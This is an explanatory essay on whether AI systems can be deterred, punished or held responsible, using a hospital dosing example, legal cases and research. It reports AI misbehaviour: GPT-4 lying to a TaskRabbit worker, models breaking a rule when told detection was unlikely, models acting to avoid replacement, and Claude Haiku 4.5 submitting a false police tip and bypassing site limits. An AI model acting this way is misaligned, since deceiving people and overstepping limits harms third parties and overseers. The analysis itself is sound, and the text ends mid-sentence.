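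It is unclear whether every conversation with an AI model pursues the same goals or each has its own. If the goals are the same, ending one conversation is no loss, since thousands of others carry on. If each has its own, ending one might be a loss, but punishing the next conversation for what the previous one did would be like punishing one person for another's crimes.

Philosophers have proposed several candidates for what could have something to lose. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) distinguishes a physical instance, such as a chip running the model at a given moment, from a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, whichever chips run it. It favours the virtual instance over the other established candidates, but adds two more based on personas, the stable characters a model can produce. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that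 a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

If the Assistant is what has something to lose, it might lose little even if the model were deleted, provided the developers had trained a successor with the same character. However, *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) holds that two systems could have the same functional self, meaning roughly the same organisation of character and behaviour, and still be separate candidates for moral concern. In that case, a benefit to one would not make up for a loss to the other.

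Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, the numbers that training produced, partly so that models have less reason to resist retirement. As Arbel and colleagues point out, the promise can reassure a system only if a model run from the preserved weights would share its goals. Likewise, a threat to delete the weights would not deter a system that cared only about finishing its current task.

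Many AI agents are also harder to identify as a single system than a chatbot is. One agent may start a dozen copies of itself, pass part of the work to another company's model and shut the copies down when they finish. If the hospital's system used one copy to read the notes, another to look up the drug and a third to write the recommendation, none of them would still be running by the time the patient fell ill.

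### Why training is more like forming a habit

Training by reward can make an error less likely to recur, as sanctions can. In the earlier example, one unrewarded wrong dose cut the probability of repeating it from 12% to about 3%. However, the doctor's fear of dismissal affects her while she is deciding what to prescribe. Training changes the model only after it has answered, and it works whether or not the model represents any penalty.

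A driver who began wearing a seat belt to avoid fines may eventually fasten it without thinking, even on a private road where police could not stop her. A trained model is in a similar position, because nobody scores its answers once a hospital is using it. If it gave the right dose only to avoid a penalty, it would have little reason to do so after training.

The doctor's fear of dismissal can also cover mistakes she has never made, whereas training by reward shapes a model's habits using answers it has actually produced. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a particular error on each attempt, there is only about a 10% chance that the error will appear in 1,000 attempts. Developers cannot directly penalise an error that never appears, though penalising similar errors may help.

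The model may also learn a narrower lesson than its developers intended. Arbel and colleagues compare it to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating indoors. The puppy may learn only to avoid urinating in the living room and still do it in the bedroom. A dosing system might similarly learn to check doses only for drugs that appeared in training.

Researchers could test whether a model had learned a habit or something more like fear by giving it the same notes twice, saying once that pharmacists would check every dose and once that nobody would. A model with a good habit should do equally well both times. If it made more errors when told that nobody would check, it would be acting as though detection mattered to it. The hospital should prefer the habit, because patients need the right dose even when nobody checks.

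### Threats and promises

Users have tried to motivate models more directly, by telling them that something good or bad will happen to them. The blogger minimaxir (2024) discovered the idea by accident in March 2023, when he added the threat "or you will DIE" to make a chatbot obey a long list of rules. He later found that offering a tip seemed to make a model behave more consistently. In May 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

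In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether threats and tips improve AI models' performance. They offered models between $1,000 and $1 trillion and tried several threats, including physical violence. According to *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*, a news report on the tests, neither threats nor tips affected performance. Search Engine Journal reports that some prompts improved answers by up to 36% on some questions, but that the researchers warned users to expect unpredictable results. Almost any change of wording can change a model's answer to a question that is hard for it, so a threat that helps with one question and harms another is not evidence that the model is trying harder.

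Other researchers have found much the same. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. Promising to pay for correct answers had no detectable effect. Some tasks left little room for improvement, since the models already got every addition right. They averaged only 27% at counting zeros, which left much more room, but the researchers limited the length of each answer, including the reasoning, and this may have kept a model from working longer. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that angry wording also had little effect, changing accuracy by about 0.1%.

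These results do not show that a model could never have anything to lose. The promises were false, and a model might have ignored them for that reason. A person would probably not try harder either if a stranger sent them a message offering a trillion dollars for a correct answer. Most models also have no way to spend money.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) dealt with part of this problem by offering outcomes that the models seemed to prefer. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a supposed competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked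 either high or low. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 77% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 41% |

(50% would mean no difference.) The models could write better when told to, but they did not do so for outcomes they had said they preferred. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the consequences did affect their writing. But none of the outcomes was a loss to the model itself, so the experiment shows only that a model's stated preferences do not necessarily motivate its work.

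An agent that plays a game can be penalised within it. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. People often contribute more when they can pay to punish those who contribute too little. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment did not raise contributions among language model agents of any size tested.

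### Fines that fall on someone else

Fines can nevertheless change what AI agents do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a purchasing assistant choosing a printer toner supplier for an imaginary company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but a state regulation required the company to use one with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200. When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time.

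The researchers then added to the instructions that a violation was unlikely to be noticed and carried a fine of $2,400. Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule only 34% of the time and Gemma 4 only 48%, although five models still obeyed it every time. When the instructions said an audit was likely and raised the fine to $7,200, Gemini again obeyed every time.

The deterrence formula explains what Gemini did. Breaking the rule saved $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance and "likely" means 80%, the expected cost was $240 for the small fine and $5,760 for the large one. People sometimes react to small fines the same way. Okamoto and colleagues cite a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which a daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

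But the company would have paid the fine, so Gemini's behaviour does not show that the model had anything to lose. It shows that a model can take account of someone else's losses, much as an accountant might weigh a client's tax penalties. DeBardeleben similarly distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. The difference may not matter much to the hospital, because a system that gave enough weight to the harm an overdose would do to the patient would have a reason to check the dose, even if the system itself had nothing to lose.

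This is another problem for the motive argument, because someone with nothing to lose can still be careful on another's behalf. The experiment also shows that such care can be fragile, since a single sentence about enforcement undid it in some models.

### Masley's case for correction

Masley thinks that people already have more power over computers than the ability to punish them would give. He imagines a manager who kills an employee for being half a second slower than his younger colleagues, and another who performs brain surgery on a woman who keeps giving wrong answers. Treating people this way would be monstrous, but developers routinely do the equivalent to software. Computers also "live in a totalitarian surveillance state", he writes, since developers can record everything they do.

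Masley's main example is a driverless Waymo car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Everyone could see whose car it was, and bad publicity gives a large company a strong reason to improve its cars. A human driver who hits a pet may speed away before anyone can read the number plate. Even someone who kills a person while driving drunk in Florida may eventually be allowed to drive again. Masley concludes that people already hold computers to much higher standards than they hold one another.

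The same advantages would apply in the hospital. Staff could keep a record of every recommendation and switch the system off that afternoon. If they dismissed the doctor instead, another doctor could make the same mistake the next day. A system that people can inspect and correct may well prevent harm better than one that is afraid of losing something.

However, developers can correct a system without answering to the person it harmed. Suppose they fix the dosing error within a week and tell nobody. Future patients are safer, but the daughter of the man who received the overdose still does not know why it happened, and nobody has offered her father anything.

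She also has no power to demand the correction. The company usually monitors its own system and decides whether to change it. If an insurer's system wrongly rejects claims, the insurer may profit from the error. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company has really changed its model, whereas they can usually tell whether a doctor still works at a hospital. Masley might reply that people can put pressure on the company, but then they are holding the company accountable, not the computer.

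Masley's comparison with surgery also makes correction sound more precise than it is. The surgeon in his comparison finds the faulty part of the brain and rewires it. An engineer can sometimes do the same with a faulty line in ordinary software. But a language model has billions of numbers, and developers usually change its behaviour by training it on more examples, with results they cannot fully predict. In April 2025, OpenAI updated a version of ChatGPT in ways that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts and negative emotions. OpenAI soon reversed the update, which supports Masley's point that withdrawing a bad system is easy, but the episode also shows that a change meant to improve a model can make it worse.

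Testing can partly make up for this. If a corrected dosing system makes no errors in 1,000 test cases, the hospital can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases is below 0.3%. The doctor in the earlier example who looks up every dose makes an error 0.2% of the time, so it would take about 1,500 cases without an error to show with the same confidence that the system was at least as safe. Nobody could test a doctor this thoroughly before letting her return to work. But the tests would be little evidence of how the system handles patients unlike those in the test cases.

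### Giving AI agents assets and a registration

Correction also requires somebody willing and able to do it. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, worry about AI agents that have no such person. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue.

Maritime law deals with a similar problem. A ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If the owner does not settle the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. The court can do this without anyone believing the ship is conscious. Leibo and colleagues think legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so a society could make an AI agent liable to sanctions without letting the agent vote.

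They make several suggestions for such agents:

- An agent could have to hold its own capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do. They call this a "digital peculium", after the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to do business with.
- An agent could have to register before it does business. A court could then take away its registration, and other agents and companies would refuse to deal with it.
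- A court could seize an agent's capital or order someone to stop its software from running.

An agent could escape these sanctions by copying itself and registering under a new name, as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to avoid its debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest recording which agent created which, requiring a deposit for each identity, or putting new agents on probation if their operator has already been sanctioned.

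How much a victim would receive depends on the size of the fund. Under Roman law, the *peculium* limited what the owner had to pay. If an agent with $100,000 caused $1 million of harm and its owner owed nothing more, the victim would receive a tenth of the loss. The owner would also have less reason to choose a safe agent. Compulsory insurance could pay victims more, and an insurer might charge more for an agent with a bad record. But if the owner pays the higher premium, only the owner has a reason to be careful because of it.

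Arbel and colleagues want the agents themselves to respond to the law. They propose an "A-corp", a company that people own but AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate, which its AI managers could share with other systems. Whatever their goals, the managers would need money and computing power, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep the certificate from systems that might waste the company's assets. An A-corp whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave, over time, like single agents with consistent goals, so the law would not need to specify in advance whether the conversation, the weights or the persona was responsible.

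A fine could work for an AI agent that pursues long-term goals and needs resources to reach them. It would do little to a dosing system that reads one patient's notes, gives an answer and stops, because that system has no later plan for the fine to disrupt.

Even a powerful system with no concern for people might obey the law if the penalty for breaking it were severe enough. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of a system that needs zinc and can either buy it or steal it. The paper argues that the system will buy the zinc if stealing it would lead to a large enough fine, a limit on its electricity and computing power, or the loss of a deposit. This holds only if the government can impose the penalty and considers it worthwhile, so a system strong enough to evade the government would have no such reason to obey.

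Other agents might apply sanctions too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every registered agent would be tied to a legal person, and agents that dealt with a rule-breaker would restrict what it could do until it had put things right. It is unknown whether one agent's disapproval would change another's later behavior.

Giving an AI system something to lose could also backfire. In tests, some models have acted to avoid being replaced, so a system that feared a penalty could have a reason to hide its mistakes. The doctor had the same reason to alter her patient's notes. DeBardeleben warns that trying to recreate punishment for machines could "convert a delegation problem into an evasion problem". An AI agent with access to its own records might be able to hide an error more easily than any doctor could.

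### Bryson's objection

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks that nobody should present an AI system as responsible or make it a legal person. In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), she argues that legal deterrence depends on people suffering when they lose status, freedom or property, and that nobody could build an AI system that such losses would deter in the way they deter a person, or even another social animal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that responsibility must stay with the people and organisations that develop and use AI systems.

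Bryson also argues that people would abuse the arrangement. She calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". A shell company has little or no business of its own, and its owners may use it to hide assets or escape debts. Similarly, a manufacturer could transfer a dangerous product to an AI system with a small bank account and tell the victims to sue the system.

Bryson would instead hold the manufacturer or operator to account, as with other products. Companies would have to record who wrote the code, what data they used and how they tested the system, and they would be liable for harm unless they could prove they had taken proper care. She does not accept that AI is too complicated for this, because societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than a computer.

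Her claim about suffering is stronger than it needs to be. A penalty deters if the prospect of it changes what someone does, and a fine that fell on somebody else changed what Gemini did. An A-corp might avoid fines without feeling anything. But a person's fear of losing her home is much more dependable than a model's response to a sentence in its instructions. Bryson's argument about shell companies would also hold even if AI systems responded perfectly to fines, because the owner could still move the profits out and leave the system to face the penalties.

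Leibo and colleagues reply that requiring every AI system to have a human sponsor will not always work. The sponsor may die, hide, or escape liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the system did. Bryson's rule addresses that argument, because an owner who could not prove proper care would be liable anyway, but it does not help when nobody can find the owner. Seizing the agent's money and shutting it down would then compensate the victim and prevent further harm, much as arresting a ship does, whether or not the agent had ever feared either measure.

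A company made the hospital's dosing system, the hospital chose to use it, and both have money and reputations to lose. Giving the system a bank account would not make it check doses more carefully, and might let the company and the hospital pay the patient's family less.

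## Who answers when an AI system cannot

The company and the hospital can compensate the patient's family, but that does not settle whether anyone was to blame for the overdose. Suppose the developers tested their system thoroughly, the hospital chose it because it made fewer errors than its doctors, and the nurse gave the dose that hospital policy required. The patient is in intensive care even though nobody was careless.

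The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave such cases their name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known what it might do.
2. A machine that learns can do harm that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
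4. Therefore nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning machines do.

The second premise is less plausible for older machines. If a lift falls, the maker is to blame for using a weak cable, or the owner for skipping inspections. A programmer who typed "10" instead of "1" into an ordinary dosing program would be to blame for the overdoses that followed. But the language model's error came from its training, and nobody typed in the wrong dose. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) quotes Matthias's explanation that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. Matthias feared that such gaps in responsibility would undermine society's moral framework and the basis of legal liability.

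Robert Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that a gap like this would make some weapons immoral to use, because a just war requires someone to answer for each killing. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have already surrendered. The programmers may have an excuse if they warned the army that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets. The commander could not predict which targets it would choose. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. However, a commander who read the warning and sent the aircraft anyway is more to blame, because he knew he was risking the lives of people his own soldiers would have had to spare.

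John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, is more concerned with people's desire to see someone suffer for a serious harm. If a robot did the harm and no human deserves punishment, nobody can rightly satisfy that desire. The survey by Lima and colleagues supports part of this, since people wanted to punish machines while doubting that punishment would achieve anything. Gogoshin (2024) writes in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that Danaher thinks the public relies on the law to manage its desire for retribution, and may stop trusting the law if the law cannot do this.

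Some philosophers reply that the desire for retribution is not worth satisfying. Gogoshin doubts that this answers Danaher's worry, presumably because people can lose trust in the law even if what they want from it is unreasonable. Gogoshin prefers Peter Königs's answer that sanctions aimed at preventing future harm could satisfy the public's desire for justice. Psychologists would have to test whether they would, but the "satisfaction gap" that Ungless and colleagues describe gives some reason to doubt it.

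### Whether anyone had control

Calderonio argues that machines depend on people to start them. He begins with a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a research group. GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had suggested using the worker and prompted GPT-4 to reason about its reply, but nobody had told it to lie.

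To work out who is responsible for something like the lie, Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs by itself once somebody presses a start button. When the factory builds the car in the blueprint, he thinks that person is responsible for the result. One day, a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for this car, since she could neither foresee nor control the change. But he denies that the robots decided anything. They were carrying out a program that let them adapt, and unlike an animal, which can ignore a stimulus, they could not refuse to start.

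Refusal is a poor way to distinguish people from current AI systems, because language models often refuse requests. Calderonio could answer that someone has to run a model before it can refuse. But the need for a start button shows only that a person made some choice first. The person who presses it each morning may know nothing about how the robots adapt, while the engineer who let them redesign a car without anyone's approval had much more control over the risk. In the hospital, the nurse may start the system for each patient, but managers decided how far staff should rely on it.

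Those managers could also foresee more than Matthias's argument suggests. If the system gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and the hospital uses it for 50,000 doses a year, the managers can expect about 50 wrong doses a year, although they cannot know which patients will receive them. So the second premise is true only if it means that nobody could foresee this particular overdose. But blame usually requires only that someone could foresee harm of that kind. A driver who runs red lights is to blame for hitting a cyclist even though he had no idea which cyclist he would hit.

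The managers are then to blame unless they had a good enough reason to take the risk. If the hospital's doctors get two doses in 1,000 wrong, the system prevents about 50 overdoses a year, and choosing it was probably right. Nobody is to blame for the overdoses that remain, but this already happens without AI, such as when a patient dies of a rare reaction to a drug that a doctor prescribed correctly.

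Still, some of the doctors' 100 errors would have been careless, and the families in those cases would have had someone to blame. After the system replaces the doctors, there are 50 errors and perhaps no one to blame for any of them. A family might reasonably mind this, but it would be strange to accept 50 more overdoses a year to avoid it.

A real gap in responsibility remains when a machine does something that would be wrong if a person did it, and no human took an unreasonable risk. Sparrow's aircraft would be an example if years of careful testing had revealed no sign that it might attack prisoners. Such cases are probably rarer than cases where somebody released a system too early, tested it too little or ignored a warning.

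Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks responsibility takes several forms, so when people can't hold someone or something responsible in one way, they can still do so in another. Even if nobody deserves resentment for the overdose, the patient's daughter can demand reasons from the managers, and the managers can restrict or correct the system. Tigard is right that these responses remain possible, but Matthias could accept all of them and still hold that nobody is to blame.

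### What people lose when there is nobody to blame

Gogoshin accepts that responsibility gaps exist but denies that they are unique to AI or make matters significantly worse. Gogoshin surveys what philosophers think blame is for, to find out what people lose when nobody is to blame. Altehenger and Menges also mention some of these uses, such as changing behaviour and protesting. Resentment can also teach people to notice moral reasons they had missed. Paulina Sliwa adds that blame tells people what duties a wrong has created, such as a duty to apologise.

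Gogoshin thinks the main aims of these uses are to get people to behave responsibly and to take responsibility. Neither aim requires anyone to deserve suffering. Blame also does harm, and Gogoshin thinks writers on responsibility gaps have largely ignored the evidence of this. Gogoshin therefore suggests worrying less about how hard AI systems are to control and more about the people behind them and what those people want.

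The evidence from medicine partly supports this. Fear of lawsuits does not seem to make doctors much more careful, and fear of blame gives them a reason to hide mistakes. If the hospital could prevent overdoses by retraining its system and rewarding staff who report errors, it would not need a culprit. But if it did this without telling the patient's daughter, it would have met only the first of Gogoshin's aims. Nobody would have taken responsibility, because that requires someone to come forward, and it may have to be someone who did nothing wrong.

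### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), they suggest that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check", voluntarily accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if the agreement is her only connection to it. In exchange, she would get the prestige of her position.

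A doctor accepts similar responsibility when she signs a prescription, but she chooses the dose herself. Suppose a hospital's medical director agrees in advance to answer for whatever the dosing system does. She takes all the care anyone could reasonably expect, and the system still makes a fatal error on average once in 100,000 doses. At 50,000 doses a year, she has about a 39% chance each year of having to answer for at least one death. Over five years, the chance is about 92%.

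Whether this is fair depends on what she has agreed to take on. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan can fairly have to repay it, although she never spent the money. The director can likewise agree to meet the families, explain what happened and arrange compensation, and perhaps even to resign. But signing a form does not make her careless. Blaming her for a death means accusing her of caring too little about the patient or taking too little trouble. If she did neither, the accusation is false, and punishing her would be like imprisoning a volunteer in a murderer's place.

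Mason's account of taking responsibility, as Gogoshin reports it, gives another reason for doubt. In work from 2018, Mason holds that people can become responsible for things they do not fully control, such as acts that express their own biases, by taking responsibility for them. But she thinks this applies only to a person's own actions. That would include the director's decision to use the system but not the system's choice of dose.

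Maximilian Kiener (2022) avoids much of this problem in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* He thinks a person can make herself *answerable* for harm an AI system causes simply by declaring that she will answer for it, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. She can do this before or after the harm. Kiener rejects the idea that a commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon does.

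It is fairer to ask the director to be answerable, which doesn't require her to pretend that she was at fault. She did not choose 10 milligrams, so she cannot give her reasons for choosing it. But she can tell the patient's daughter why the hospital trusted the system, what tests the hospital ran and what investigators have found since. If she doesn't know something, she can find out.

The weakness of Kiener's proposal is that it is easy to declare responsibility. The director's declaration would mean more if she could stop the system, see its records and spend the hospital's money on compensation. These powers would also make the arrangement fairer to her. Gogoshin cites Daniel Dennett's view that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain more control and have fewer accidents. A director who knows she will have to face the next family has a reason to demand better tests, but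 she also needs the authority to get them.

Without that authority, a person who accepts responsibility in advance can become a hired scapegoat. In imperial Germany, the law required newspapers to name a responsible editor, and some employed a *Sitzredakteur*, a nominal editor whose main job was to go to prison when the paper broke the press laws. He had agreed to this and his employer paid him, but the arrangement still let the people who decided what to print escape the consequences. An AI company could do the same by giving a junior employee the title of "responsible officer" but no power to delay a release.

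### The nearest person

More often, responsibility falls on someone who never agreed to take it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. But blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers instead.

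One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The designers had decided what the light would show, and the operators had to act on it, so the easy explanation of operator error leaves out the designers' part in the accident.

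The nurse is in a similar position, though the hospital may describe her as the human check on the dosing system. Suppose she gives 60 doses in a shift and the system gets one in 1,000 wrong. She will see a wrong dose about once every 17 shifts, and after the 1,000 or so correct recommendations in between, she will come to think that checking is a waste of time. She is there mainly to take the blame if the hospital also gives her only ten seconds per dose and makes her write a report whenever she overrides the system.

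Not every operator who gets the blame is a crumple zone. If the screen had shown a red warning that the dose was ten times the usual maximum, and the nurse had clicked past it to finish early, it would be reasonable to blame her. For blame to be fair, she needs enough information to notice the error, enough time to check it and the authority to refuse the dose. A hospital could test whether its nurses have these by occasionally adding a wrong dose to a training exercise and counting how many nurses catch it. If only 5% do, requiring a nurse to sign for each dose does little to protect patients, and it makes little sense to blame a nurse who misses an error.

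Mock jurors seem prone to this mistake. When they could no longer blame the AI system, many moved its share of the fault to the user or the victim. Companies may also find it cheaper to have a person sign off on a system's output than to fix the system. The claim that only a human can take responsibility makes it easier for companies to do this if people stop asking whether the person who signs had any control.

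### Who has to pay

Courts often decide who should pay for a machine's mistake without deciding who deserves blame for it. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's discount for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Under the policy on a page of the airline's website that the chatbot linked to, passengers could not claim the discount after they had travelled. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia.

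In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It decided that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal did not need to name a careless employee. Its decision does not bind other courts, but it deals with Löhr's puzzle about chatbots' promises, because Moffatt could bring a claim against the airline whether or not the chatbot could promise anything.

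A California law, AB 316, bars a version of Air Canada's argument. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The maker of the dosing system could not tell a Californian court that the system caused the overdose on its own, but it could still use other defences, such as that the overdose did not cause the patient's illness, that the hospital was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. The last of these is close to Matthias's second premise. A victim who has to prove negligence could therefore still lose because no human was negligent.

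The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims do not have to prove negligence, only that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed them. In judging whether a product is defective, courts have to consider its ability to keep learning after release, so learning alone does not excuse the maker. If a product is so complex that a victim would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its effects, a court can presume them, and the maker then has to disprove them.

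The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If the hospital bought its dosing system in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether those rules cover software. The new directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. In many countries, makers will still escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

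Liability without fault can make a company careful even if nobody there is to blame. If each overdose costs the company $1 million, reducing them from 50 a year to 40 saves it $10 million a year. However, Calderonio cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's complaint about "techno-legal solutionism", the habit of treating a rule about who pays as though it also settled who is morally responsible. A legislature can decide by convention that the maker pays, just as it can decide which side of the road people drive on, but it cannot decide that the maker did wrong or make anyone there explain the overdose to the patient's daughter.

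### A false tip to the police

A recent case caused almost no damage to pay for, but people still wanted an answer. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, had been told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about homicides. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in the tip form for one of the murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember seeing someone nearby who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that it left the name and contact fields empty.

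The website's records listed the message as spam, and it never reached the police. The police learned of it on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Two days later, Anthropic published a report on this and other incidents. Anthropic had found the incidents in a review of its models' activity that began in July, according to Sizov's *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents", 2026).

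Anthropic, rather than Claude, explained the incidents. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic described most of the behaviour as a form of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This fits some of the other incidents, in which Claude got around a fee or a limit on one of its tools. It explains the murder tip less well, because it is not obvious what restriction Claude was working around when it made up a witness.

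The police directed their criticism at people. They said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they also objected that nobody had told them for months. Police officials then met representatives of Anthropic, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026). Claude could easily have apologized, but it could not have explained why the company had taken so long to inform them.

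Anthropic notified the government agencies involved in the incidents and briefed the White House. It said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Sizov writes that access will stay off until the company is confident it can control its agents.

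This looks at first like a responsibility gap. Pennsylvania makes it a crime for people to pretend to give the police information about an offence when they know they have none. A person who sent the same tip could have been prosecuted. Claude is not a legal person, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone at the company knew about the tip when Claude sent it. So probably no one can be punished for the lie under criminal law.

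But somebody had set the model to work on live websites. Probably nobody at Anthropic foresaw a false murder tip, but they could easily have foreseen that a model carrying out invented tasks on random pages would eventually submit a form it should not. If, for example, one page in 1,000 has a sensitive form and the model visits 5,000 pages, the chance that it never comes across one is less than 1%. The company could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting anything, and its decision to cut off web access shows that it had this kind of control. Its staff can therefore answer for how they set up the task, even if none of them can answer for the lie as its author.

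Anthropic said the incidents it had found had "minimal real-world impact". For the murder tip, this was partly luck. If the message had looked less like spam and had described a real neighbour, detectives might have questioned an innocent man. A company whose false tip has no effect could have been just as careless as one whose false tip leads to an arrest, like Wolf's two drivers.

The police also depended on Anthropic to find the tip, recognise that it mattered and tell them. With a human informant, they could at least have asked who sent it. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents to the people affected within a fixed time would give those people someone to question while the facts are fresh, though it would not make Claude any more responsible.

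## What follows for medicine, law, driving and science

The blame argument and the motive argument lead to different advice about which jobs to give AI systems. A good enough safety record can replace a motive to be careful, but it cannot make a system fit for blame. A system that gets one dose in a million wrong is no better able to answer for that error than one that gets one in a hundred wrong.

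Whether a system can take responsibility matters more in some jobs than in others. A smoke alarm only has to go off when there is a fire, but part of a government minister's job is to justify her decisions to parliament. A machine that chose the same policies could write a speech defending them, but parliament would have nobody to hold to what the speech said.

Most professional work falls in between. Laws and professional rules often deal with this by requiring a person to sign what the machine produces. The signature protects people if the signer might notice an error and stop it, but otherwise it mainly identifies someone to blame.

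### Medicine

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled it did not plan to intervene. The system exchanges messages with the patient and looks up what pharmacies have dispensed to them, and can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

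The system covers about 190 common drugs. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, so it could not have turned 1 milligram into 10. But it might renew a dose that was right a year ago and is now too high because the patient's kidneys have weakened.

In October 2026, Utah went further and authorised an AI system made by Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, ABC News reports in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. Nolla says no other American state regulator has allowed AI to issue initial prescriptions.

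Both systems begin under close supervision and earn more independence in stages:

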